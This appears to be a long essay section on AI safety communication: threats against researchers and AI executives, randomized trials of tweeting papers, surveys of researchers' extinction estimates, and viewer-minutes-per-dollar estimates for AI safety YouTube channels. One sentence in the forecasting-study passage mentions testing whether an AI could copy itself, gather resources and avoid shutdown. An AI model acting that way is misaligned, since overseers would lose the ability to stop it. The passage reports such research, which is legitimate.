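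In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. Of these, 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% had received death threats. Those attacked most often were also the most likely to say it had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again. Scientists who had been threatened were probably more likely to respond, so the true rates may be lower. The rates may also be lower for AI researchers, because most AI research does not affect everybody's daily life as COVID-19 did.

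In July 2018 Twitter chose a team that included Rebekah Tromble of Leiden University and Patricia Rossini of Syracuse University to study civility on the platform. Critics soon found old tweets in which team members had criticised Donald Trump, and took them as proof that the project would help Twitter censor conservatives. According to Times Higher Education's *Threatened scholars* (2019), 24,000 tweets mentioned someone on the team within 36 hours. That count includes friendly mentions, but Tromble and Rossini both received threats, and police stepped up patrols around Tromble's house. She had insomnia and panic attacks for two to three weeks.

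The project was not designed to flag or censor anyone's tweets, but Rossini found it impossible to explain this to so many critics at once. Anyone who has written a lot of tweets risks similar criticism, because a stranger can search for the worst one years later.

### Hostility around AI safety

In 2022 a LessWrong user posted 20 screenshots of tweets attacking AI safety. Many were poorly reasoned and some were personal insults. The user worried that such tweets were circulating among researchers making AI systems more powerful, and asked whether the field could improve its image. Several readers found the collection reassuring. The user had gone looking for hostile tweets, and one reader thought a similar search would find hundreds about Mother Teresa. Other readers disagreed with each other about whether supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster AI development,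 were real people or a network of fake accounts. One who had watched the movement grow thought it was genuine, but admitted that this impression wasn't evidence for anyone else.

The longest-running quarrel is between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. The blogger g-simmons described how it usually goes in *A story as old as Twitter*. A safety researcher notices a pattern in a language model's text, worries about how it might affect people, and publishes the finding in language that makes the model sound human, assuming readers won't take it literally. Ethics researchers see a paper from an AI company that seems to credit a program with human abilities, and they object. This can happen repeatedly without malice on either side.

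An EA Forum commenter suggested that the ethics researchers were often angrier because mainstream AI researchers, anonymous trolls and some popular writers close to EA had attacked them harshly. The commenter said they could reasonably feel that people connected to EA were among their attackers, even if safety researchers themselves had been friendly. Another commenter doubted that they had been friendly, and said that safety people usually talk as if fairness research were somewhere between useless and very slightly good. A third replied that plenty of people who worry about AI risk want a truce.

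Some AI safety people fear that these arguments harm their own side. One LessWrong commenter thought the community had mostly kept out of earlier culture wars, but would find it harder to stay out of this one because members care about AI and about what outsiders think of it. Another writer made a chart where people could mark their estimates for specific claims about AI, hoping Twitter users would compare these instead of calling each other doomers and accelerationists. An effective altruist who had criticised the movement on Twitter deleted the tweets after readers took them in ways they hadn't been intended, and apologised for being off-hand and unconstructive.

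These are all anecdotes, and there seems to be no survey of how many people in EA or AI safety have received threats, feel anxious about posting, or have left Twitter as a result. The research on other academics shows what can happen to people in these fields, but not how often it does.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

AI companies' staff have been targets too. At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Security staff put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas later that day, after he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. Officers said they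 found a document that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors.

Early reports described a second attack two days later, when police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun near the house. OpenAI's spokesperson said the incident had nothing to do with Altman.

The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that the suspect had published six long essays that year. In one, he predicted that AI would wipe out humanity and praised people who are willing to kill for an idea. He had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, about two years earlier. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had posted 34 messages, that moderators had warned him about one, and that he had no other involvement with the group.

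Altman responded with a blog post in which he called the fear of AI "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). He did not single out social media. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*, he mentioned a recent "incendiary article" and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words. The article was probably a long *New Yorker* story about him from the week before.

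Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, gave the AI safety side's answer. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he condemned the attack without exceptions, and argued that violence would be immoral even if it worked and that nothing does more harm to a cause. But he would not stop telling people that AI may kill everyone, because he believes it. He admitted that it would become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging violence. He also noted that threats against public figures had risen across American politics, a rise that can't be attributed to AI. He was most scared by the ordinary Instagram users who cheered the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction.

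Rhetoric may have contributed to the attack, because someone who believes that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone may come to see attacking them as self-defence. The suspect seems to reason this way in his essay, where he blames "a few insecure men at the top". Yet very many people have come across the same warnings and attacked nobody. Altman himself signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the suspect appeared in court in July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported new details about his mental health. It isn't possible to tell from one case how much the warnings mattered compared with everything else in a person's life.

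PauseAI argued that peaceful campaigning makes violence less likely, because people with no outlet for their fears may act alone. The argument serves PauseAI's interests, just as a call for calmer language serves the head of a company under criticism, and neither claim has much evidence behind it. It isn't certain that the suspect in the OpenAI firebomb attack acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and might have helped him.

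Campaigners can avoid certain kinds of language without hiding what they believe. John Sherman's remark about burning down the labs, which ended his job at the Center for AI Safety, added nothing to the case that AI is dangerous. LessWrong users argued about aggressive language after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A critic had called the X posts of one user, who had 150,000 followers, too aggressive. The user replied that he could not remember ever calling for violence, and that shooting someone is aggression but tweeting isn't. The critic answered that words can be aggressive too.

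Ellis and colleagues found that the San Francisco police had responded to several threats against staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Five days after the petrol bomb, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was going to be killed. He said he had come to give a warning, and nobody was hurt or arrested. Critics of AI companies also receive threats. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, as saying that an investor had called for violence against him.

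### Who bears the cost

Ten of Doerfler and colleagues' 17 interviewees were women, though that proportion might reflect whom the researchers knew. The interviewees' comparisons with their own colleagues are stronger evidence of a gender difference. One woman who had written a paper with several men was the only one of them to be seriously harassed. Universities asked some interviewees, all of them women, to help write new harassment policies, which took time away from their research. Many interviewees recommended having a thick skin, and those who did were overwhelmingly men.

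Junior researchers have less choice than senior ones about being visible. A tenured professor can leave Twitter and keep their job and reputation, but a doctoral student may need to be known to get hired. *Risky Research*, a safety guide by Marwick, Kaufman and colleagues for people who study the internet, lists a researcher's visibility as a risk in itself, along with politically charged topics, criticism of technology companies and membership of a marginalised group. Marwick and colleagues add that a large audience can sometimes protect a researcher who also has a reputation and people who will help.

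A pseudonym lets someone argue about AI without involving their employer or family, but that protection ends once somebody identifies them. In December 2023, *Forbes* named the man behind Beff Jezos, the best-known effective accelerationist (e/acc) account.

These pressures affect who keeps speaking publicly. Two interviewees without children said they wouldn't do the same work if they had any, and some parents had already avoided certain topics. Similar pressures on AI safety would leave Twitter to people with secure jobs, few dependants and a liking for argument, whether or not they were the best at explaining AI. Advice about using Twitter would also be skewed, because most people who write guides to it did well there.

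The risk of harassment makes it less attractive for charities to ask staff to tweet instead of paying for a branded account, as Grace Adams suggests. Staff who tweet under their own names can't leave a pile-on behind at the end of the workday, as an employee running the charity's account can.

The usual protections have only modest evidence behind them:

| Protection | What Doerfler and colleagues' interviewees reported | What it costs |
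|---|---|---|
| Ignoring replies and blocking people | Many called this the most effective strategy | The user misses corrections and new contacts, and some harassers enjoy being blocked |
| Limiting who can reply, or filtering out slurs | Several found it helpful | Strangers with something useful to add may not get through |
| Reporting posts to Twitter | Mostly useless, and one harasser boasted that a report had failed | Time, and further distress |
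| Answering back in public | Could make matters much worse, though one professor ran a successful campaign against a politician | Time, and sometimes a reputation for being difficult |
| Support from an employer | People who had it were more optimistic and kept working on contentious topics | Staff time, and sometimes money for security |

Nobody assigned these measures at random, so people who recovered after blocking their harassers might have recovered anyway. The interviews also date from 2020, and since late 2024 X has let blocked users read the public posts of whoever blocked them, though they still can't reply.

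Tromble and Rossini protected themselves in a simple way that doesn't depend on the platform. Each gave her Twitter account to a friend, who read the messages and reported the worst. Tromble regretted watching the messages herself for so long before doing this. The friends had to read some unpleasant tweets, but the tweets were not about them.

Marwick and colleagues warn that a researcher can follow all of their advice and still face serious threats, and they want institutions to take on much of the responsibility. Large universities can set up teams for this. Many EA and AI safety organisations have only a few staff, but before anyone posts, they could still decide who will read the replies, who will call the police and who will pay if an employee has to move out for a week.

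## Researchers as the audience: does Twitter change what experts read and believe?

People who tweet about AI safety despite the insults usually hope that the people who build AI are reading. AI builders choose what to work on, and politicians and journalists ask them whether the danger is real, so persuading a thousand of them could matter more than persuading a thousand ordinary voters. The evidence on whether Twitter reaches experts is much better than the evidence on whether it changes their minds.

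### Who follows scientists

In *Scientists on Twitter* (2018), the marine ecologists Isabelle Côté and Emily Darling asked whether scientists who tweet reach the public or mostly each other. From a list of about 450 ecologists and evolutionary biologists on Twitter, they randomly chose 110 professors who had tweeted in the previous two weeks. These professors had between 10 and 8,776 followers, with a median of 663. A marketing company supplied the profiles of all 64,666 followers, and a program sorted them by keywords such as "lecturer", "journalist" or "senator".

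On average, about 55% of a professor's followers were other scientists. Professors with fewer than about 1,000 followers mainly reached scientists, while those with more usually had mostly non-scientists. The number of journalists, conservation groups and members of the public began to climb faster at around 900 followers, and the number of politicians and officials at around 2,200. Politicians and officials were rare among all the professors' followers, and the program found 191 of them, about 0.3% of the total. *Correction* (Côté and Darling, 2018) fixed a misprint that had made this share ten times too large.

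Côté and Darling looked at each professor only once, so the threshold comes from comparing different professors' small and large accounts. A professor who was already famous might attract both more followers and more journalists. The program also counted people whose profiles contained none of its keywords as members of the public, so it would have included a doctoral student whose profile didn't mention her studies. The large accounts may therefore have had a less varied audience than they seemed to.

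The threshold is discouraging for anyone trying to reach the public, but it means that a small account may already have the right audience for reaching other researchers. Nathan Young thought that people with fewer than 500 followers would find it hard to do much good, but 500 fellow researchers would fill a large lecture hall. However, the professors were ecologists, so the pattern may not hold in other fields, and followers may not see a post or read what it links to.

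### Tweeting papers at random

In almost every field that researchers have examined, papers with more tweets also have more citations. This doesn't show that tweeting increases citations, because an exciting paper will attract both. Testing whether it does requires choosing at random which papers to tweet.

In June 2018, a network of thoracic surgeons who promote two surgery journals tested the effect of tweeting about articles. *Social Media Improves Cardiothoracic Surgery Literature Dissemination* (2019) describes how they randomly assigned 112 articles to be tweeted or to serve as controls, then tweeted four articles a day for 14 days. One surgeon wrote each tweet, and 11 others and the network's account retweeted it to about 53,000 combined followers. A year later, the surgeons reported that the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average and the control articles 0.7.

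Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, doubted this. The surgeons had not said which database their citations came from, and Davis (2020), in *Intention to Tweet*, could find only 23 of the 56 articles in the tweets from those weeks. The surgeons did not share their data, so he rebuilt the data set from an appendix to their earlier paper and published the results on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2020). The surgeons had said they included only original research, but the list contained 3 reviews and 16 editorials, including one about how Andre Agassi had helped its author through surgical training.

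After a median of 2.4 years, Davis found an average of 5.5 citations for the tweeted articles and 4.9 for the controls, a difference that could easily be chance. He doubted that the large advantage reported earlier could have vanished, since citations only accumulate. The surgeons stood by their data. A commenter on the blog pointed out that the reanalysis was only weak evidence that tweeting has no effect, which is fair given the sample of 112.

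*Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that looked more like ordinary tweeting. The 11 scientists who tweeted, including Côté, were also the paper's authors. Each had between about 4,000 and 39,000 followers at the start and chose a journal in their own field. Every month for ten months, a coordinator picked five new articles at random from each journal. The scientist tweeted one in their usual style, with a picture and a link, and left the other four as controls. The team followed the 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls for three years after each tweet.

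The tweets increased downloads. In the five journals that supplied counts, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the next day, after which the effect became unreliable. Three years later, the tweeted articles had appeared in twice as many tweets as the controls. But the tweeted articles averaged 8.6 citations in the Web of Science database, compared with 8.0 for the controls. In Google Scholar, which counts more kinds of documents, the averages were 13.4 and 12.0. Neither difference was statistically significant.

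The team also recorded that the average tweet appeared on screens 2,973 times and led to 18 clicks on the link, or about one click for every 160 views. Accounts with more followers did not reliably get more clicks. The scientist with the most followers (39,000 to 48,000) averaged two clicks per tweet, while one with 10,000 to 12,000 averaged 54.

Branch and colleagues summarise three other trials, in public health, cardiology and headache research. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* reports another, and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports the #TweetTheJournal study.

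| Trial | Articles | Promotion | Citations, promoted against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoracic surgery, as published | 112 | Tweets and retweets from 13 accounts | Gain of 3.1 against 0.7 after one year |
| Thoracic surgery, as Davis reanalysed it | 112 | The same | 5.5 against 4.9 after about 2.4 years |
| Public health | 130 | The journal's blog, Facebook page and Twitter account | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years |
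| Cardiology | 694 | Tweets and a day of free access | 12% more |
| Headache research | 48 | Press releases, graphics, news outlets and several platforms | 11% to 19% more after two years, depending on the database |
| Life sciences (Branch and colleagues) | 550 | One tweet from a well-followed scientist | 8.6 against 8.0 after three years |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | One tweet from the journal | 5.35 against 7.09 after two years |
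| #TweetTheJournal | 162 | Promotion on Twitter | Median of 1 in both groups after about a year |

Only the published thoracic surgery result shows a large effect, and faulty data or luck is a more likely explanation than the number of accounts the surgeons used. They used more accounts than Branch and colleagues did, and a commentator quoted by Chemistry World thought that several people tweeting about a paper might still increase its citations substantially. But the headache researchers ran a far bigger campaign and increased citations by less than a fifth. Luck can matter in a small trial because a few papers get most of the citations, so the result can depend on which group happens to contain them.

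The evidence for smaller gains also has problems. Free access may have helped the cardiology articles. The cardiologists' analysis also assumed that citations vary less from paper to paper than they really do, and correcting for this made their result statistically insignificant. Still, several of the trials point to a gain of around a tenth, which could be real. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed to tweet at least 330 articles to detect the difference they saw in Google Scholar, and at least 770 to detect the difference in Web of Science. Their trial makes it very unlikely that a tweet from a popular scientist quadruples a paper's citations, but it can't rule out a gain of a tenth.

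### Two accounts that machine-learning researchers read

Machine learning may be different, because its researchers are more active on Twitter and usually post papers online months before a conference publishes them. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter.

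Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for accounts that regularly share other people's new papers with a large audience, and found only two, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Together they tweeted more than 8,000 papers between December 2018 and October 2023. AK posted most of these, averaging about five a day. Half of the tweets came within 24 hours of the paper going online.

AK and Komatsuzaki did not choose papers at random, so Weissburg and colleagues paired each paper they shared, where possible, with a similar one from the same year and the same conference or journal. They matched the pairs on nine features, including the number of authors, how often other researchers had cited those authors, and the paper's subject, which they compared by computer analysis of the title and abstract. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, and their matches had 14. For Komatsuzaki,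 the medians were 31 and 12.

Matching can only remove differences that the researchers have measured, while random assignment also balances unmeasured ones, apart from chance. AK and Komatsuzaki choose papers because they find them interesting, and an interesting paper is likely to get more citations whether or not they tweet it. The nine features also leave out where the authors work. If a famous company releases a paper with popular free software, the matched paper may have equally eminent authors and the same topic but no software to download.

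Weissburg and colleagues used conference reviewers' scores to estimate the remaining differences between shared papers and their matches. Among the 939 pairs with public scores, the shared papers had scored about as well as their matches. The researchers then subtracted any difference in scores from the difference in citations. Before this correction, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely than its match to be in the more-cited half. If shared papers were also 5 points more likely to be in the better-reviewed half (an invented figure), the corrected effect would be 14 points. The real corrected effects were smaller than the uncorrected ones but still above zero.

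The correction works only if hidden advantages raise review scores as much as they raise citations. This seems doubtful, because reviewers reward careful work, while researchers also cite whatever they use, including tools that got mediocre reviews.

Reviewers may also have seen the tweets, which would make their scores a poor baseline. Either account's owner could settle the question by choosing at random which of the papers they were undecided about to tweet. Until someone does, a large effect in machine learning is plausible because so many of its researchers find papers on Twitter, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against a large effect in ecology.

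### Endorsements and jobs

The best recent experiment on academic Twitter measured hiring. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (2026), Qiu, Chen and colleagues recruited 519 economists on the 2022–2023 job market and tweeted about each one's main paper from a dedicated account. They then chose some candidates at random and asked 80 established economists, with a median of 13,450 followers, to share the tweets about those candidates' papers with a comment. The economists did so 88% of the time.

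The shared tweets got 441% more views than the others. Candidates in the control group received an average of 5.4 campus visit invitations, and the promoted candidates received about one more. Promoted women received 0.9 more job offers than the other women, who averaged three. *Can a tweet become a job offer?* (Hindi, 2026), a University of Michigan summary, adds that the promotion made no significant difference to first interviews.

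The candidates reported these outcomes themselves, and a fifth of them did not answer the final survey. It is also a little odd that promotion would affect campus visits but not the interviews that lead to them, though employers may look candidates up again when they draw up a shortlist. The experiment still shows that a tweet can change what experts do, at least when they are already choosing between people and have little information.

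*Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, a commentary on the experiment, reports that endorsements from economists with more followers brought more views, but candidates tended to get more offers when their endorsers had many citations. If the same is true of AI safety, one tweet from a respected machine-learning professor could do more than a dozen from popular accounts. However, hiring a candidate is a much smaller step than deciding that one's own field might kill everyone, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on beliefs about AI risk.

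### What AI researchers believe about extinction

Citations and downloads measure attention, and people often cite papers they disagree with. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences to find out what AI researchers believe. It asked them to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

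| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The 2022 survey finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey came after Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* and after Altman and many leading researchers had signed their statement on extinction. AI risk had never had so much publicity, on Twitter or anywhere else, yet researchers' median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. But the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Most people would attribute that change to ChatGPT and its successors, which researchers could try for themselves.

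Answers to AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys depended more on the wording of the question than on the year. In both years, the median was 5% among respondents asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It was 10% among those asked for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is only one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, and many respondents evidently had no settled number in mind.

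The share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022. Twitter could have contributed, but so could better AI systems, newspaper coverage, new safety teams at AI companies, or conversations with colleagues. All of these affected researchers at the same time, and there is no comparison group without Twitter. AI Impacts also changed whom it surveyed, inviting authors from two conferences in the first two waves and from six conferences and journals in 2023. In each wave, most of those invited did not respond, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. All three waves came before the 2026 public warnings from people inside AI companies, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

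### Eight weeks of argument

If tweets can't be shown to change experts' minds, a study of much longer exchanges offers a useful comparison. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The 11 who were concerned about AI were all experts in the subject. Most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. For eight weeks, the participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for the questions on which they most disagreed.

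From start to finish, the median concerned participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The median sceptic's estimate barely changed, rising from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The institute had no control group, so the discussions may not have caused even the small changes. It had also chosen people because they disagreed, and most had already thought about the subject, which made them harder to persuade than a typical researcher. Still, the result suggests that a thread of replies is unlikely to convert a committed sceptic. Participants said evidence would change their views more. The most useful question they found was whether, by 2030, independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage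 point.

### Which researchers have met the arguments

Researchers who have never considered the arguments may be easier to persuade. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. It is one of the basic arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous, and AI safety people had been discussing it online for well over a decade.

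The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggested explaining the ideas clearly as a good place to start. That might work, but worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so unfamiliarity could be a result of being unconcerned. The sample of 111 people was also small and may not represent experts as a whole. Still, four in five respondents had missed a central idea, which suggests that years of posting had either not reached them or been forgotten.

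In 2022 a LessWrong user collected a set of hostile tweets. One reader doubted that a typical machine-learning researcher would ever see most of them. The reader said that, apart from those by two of the writers, the tweets looked more like in-jokes from people close to rationalism and EA. Ordinary researchers might well think the worry about extinction was silly, the reader added, but that was a different question. Nobody seems to have measured who saw the tweets. The same doubt applies to supportive tweets, which probably circulate among people who already follow AI safety accounts.

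The accounts that reach many machine-learning researchers share papers. Weissburg and colleagues identified the papers AK and Komatsuzaki shared by looking for links to preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. Many AI safety researchers publish on LessWrong instead, and neither account is likely to share a post from there. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked such researchers why they didn't write for machine-learning conferences, and one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

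Krueger also said most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently, and that some who did read LessWrong decided its users were overconfident about things they didn't understand. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. These are two academics' impressions, but they describe the people Cotton-Barratt warns about in his model, who have heard of the ideas and disliked them.

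Interest in AI safety has grown since then. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Students may have become interested because of something they read on Twitter, but they could also try ChatGPT by then, and safety research had begun to offer many more jobs.

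## AI safety on YouTube: counting viewer-minutes per dollar

Some people who work on AI safety say they entered the field because of YouTube. A video can present a fuller argument than a tweet, and someone who chose to watch one is probably more willing to reconsider a view than someone arguing on Twitter. YouTube is therefore a fairly good channel by the standards of the fidelity model, though video makers can correct misunderstandings only in the comments. Videos also cost far more than tweets, so funders have reason to ask what they get for their money.

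### The main channels

Robert Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years, on his own channel and as a guest on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. He explains technical ideas at length to the camera, including instrumental convergence, which most of the experts in Field's survey had not heard of. In the March 2024 podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Soroush Pour called Miles's channel the most popular series on AI alignment. It then had 145,000 subscribers, and its top video had about 600,000 views. Miles paid for his early videos himself. He later received about $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk, and some of that went to other projects.

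Rational Animations, a team that makes animated films, had spent about $4.4 million by September 2025, including at least $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from FTX's fund. Drew Spartz had spent about $100,000 and a year of his own time on his channel, AI Species, which earns him money.

AI in Context is the newest of the four. 80,000 Hours launched it in July 2025, with a former actor, Aric Floyd, as host. It makes documentaries with a professional film crew, rented studios and props. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), the channel aimed to cause career changes, raise the status of ideas about AI risk and motivate people to act.

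### How the estimate works

The first public attempt to compare such channels came in September 2025 from Marcus Abramovitch, who helps to allocate money through the charity funding platform Manifund, and Austin Chen of Manifund. They wanted an equivalent of GiveWell, which ranks global health charities by how much good they do per dollar. Manifund had paid for some of the videos in question, so Chen was partly evaluating his own grants. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed this unit:

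quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

Dividing the total by the cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

The first three terms estimate how many minutes people spent watching. Abramovitch wrote a program that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. YouTube doesn't publish how much of each video people watch, so he assumed 33%, based on conversations with creators. When creators sent him their own records, he used those instead.

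He calculated costs by adding spending on things like editing and equipment to the value of the makers' time at a market salary, even if nobody had paid them. He then subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors, so a channel that earns more this way looks cheaper to a donor.

The other three terms are judgements. The audience factor is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world, and it rises for viewers with more influence, money or talent. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10, but thought an audience of only the US president might deserve a factor of a billion. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. If someone would swap four minutes of the video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.25. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say. A funder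 who wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would score a video making that call at 0.5.

Abramovitch watched many of the videos before choosing his scores. He also asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. All of them mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a score of 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations. He met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local social evening, and he acknowledged that this biased the answers towards people already close to AI safety. Such a survey misses the much larger number of people who watched Miles and did nothing.

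The better channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. AI Species and *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast that earns a lot from sponsors, were near the top, and AI in Context also did well despite spending over $100,000 on one video. For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that a dollar would pay someone on the average world income to watch for 10 minutes, or buy about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising. Neither figure includes the cost of making the content.

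Rational Animations had more views than any other channel in the comparison but came eighth, because the estimate divides by spending and the channel had spent more than all the others combined. Its low audience score wasn't the main reason, since it also came eighth before any quality adjustment.

### A short film as an example

A reader asked how the method would treat *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd in which television writers discuss superintelligence. It had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is 507,000 × 27 × 1/3, or about 4.56 million viewer-minutes. The reader used the $20,000 prize the film had won as a stand-in for its cost, which gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

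Nobody had scored the film for quality, so the scores below are invented. The audience and fidelity scores stay within the range Abramovitch used for real channels.

| Who is judging | Audience | Fidelity | Alignment | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no adjustment) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 228 |
| A sceptical funder | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 68 |
| A fairly sympathetic funder | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 257 |
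| An enthusiastic funder | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1,369 |
| Someone who wants faster AI development | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −342 |

The enthusiast's result is twenty times the sceptic's, although they agree on how many people watched, for how long and at what cost. Those factual inputs are uncertain too. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and podcasts, said that viewers watched only 12% of his most popular podcasts on average. At that rate, the unadjusted figure for *Writing Doom* drops to 82 viewer-minutes per dollar. If counting Shepherd's own time brought the cost to $60,000, the figure would fall to 76 even at the original viewing rate.

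The reader who proposed the example thought a story like this one would change more minds per minute than a typical AI safety video but would be unlikely to produce researchers. The formula can represent that opinion as a higher or lower score but cannot check it.

### Arguments over the numbers

Abramovitch also posted the estimate on the EA Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, where several of the creators he had ranked objected, some of them because they had found straightforward mistakes. He had underestimated the viewing time on Trazzi's TikTok account by a factor of about ten, and correcting this raised the account from 18 to 160 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Miles pointed out that Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million minutes for his channel, when the real total was 46.4 million. He put his videos for Computerphile at another 97 million. He thought the estimate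 had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15, although part of that difference came from counting only his grants as costs. Abramovitch had put the cost at $1 million, or $100,000 a year for ten years, to allow for the salary Miles could have earned elsewhere.

People repeatedly disagreed about whether to count unpaid time. Trazzi said his TikTok videos had cost $8,000, four weeks of his grant. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks at the same rate and got $26,000. The higher figure seems right for a funder deciding whether to support a channel long-term, since few people work unpaid indefinitely. A donor who wants to know what past grants achieved would reasonably use the lower one.

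Trazzi also disputed the quality scores. Abramovitch had given Trazzi's YouTube channel, *The Inside View*, an overall score of 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's, although its second most popular video was an interview with Miles. Trazzi rescored his own channel at 2.7. He later halved his fidelity score for TikTok after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through a feed would take in 90% as much as they would from the best videos. Abramovitch replied that disagreement was expected and that anyone could copy the spreadsheet and enter their own scores. An open spreadsheet makes the judgements visible, which is better than a funder's private hunch, but letting everyone choose their own scores won't produce agreement when the people with the strongest opinions about a channel's quality are the ones who run it.

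A deeper disagreement was over whether a minute is the right unit. One commenter preferred 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million people watching for an hour, even though the second adds up to more minutes. The researcher Michael Dickens also thought that a viewer's hundredth minute mattered much less than their first. Abramovitch answered that he would take 5 or 6 million viewers for an hour over 100 million for two minutes, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video shorter than a minute. He said people often change careers after one to three years of engagement. Spartz supported him by noting that advertisers pay ten to a hundred times less for a view of a short video than for a view of a long one, presumably because short videos sell less.

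Advertisers care about sales, though, and a channel trying to raise awareness of a risk may not need to sell anything. Another commenter argued that a few short clips could also lead TikTok to show a person more videos about AI. Nobody had the data to settle this. YouTube's figures don't show creators whether a hundred minutes came from one viewer or from fifty people who each watched for two.

To see how much the choice mattered, Dickens recalculated the results with a second measure, the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes per dollar, each relative to the average channel. Neither measure uses the quality scores.

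| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok account | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| *The Cognitive Revolution* | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| *The Inside View* | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| *Doom Debates* | 1 | 0.06 |

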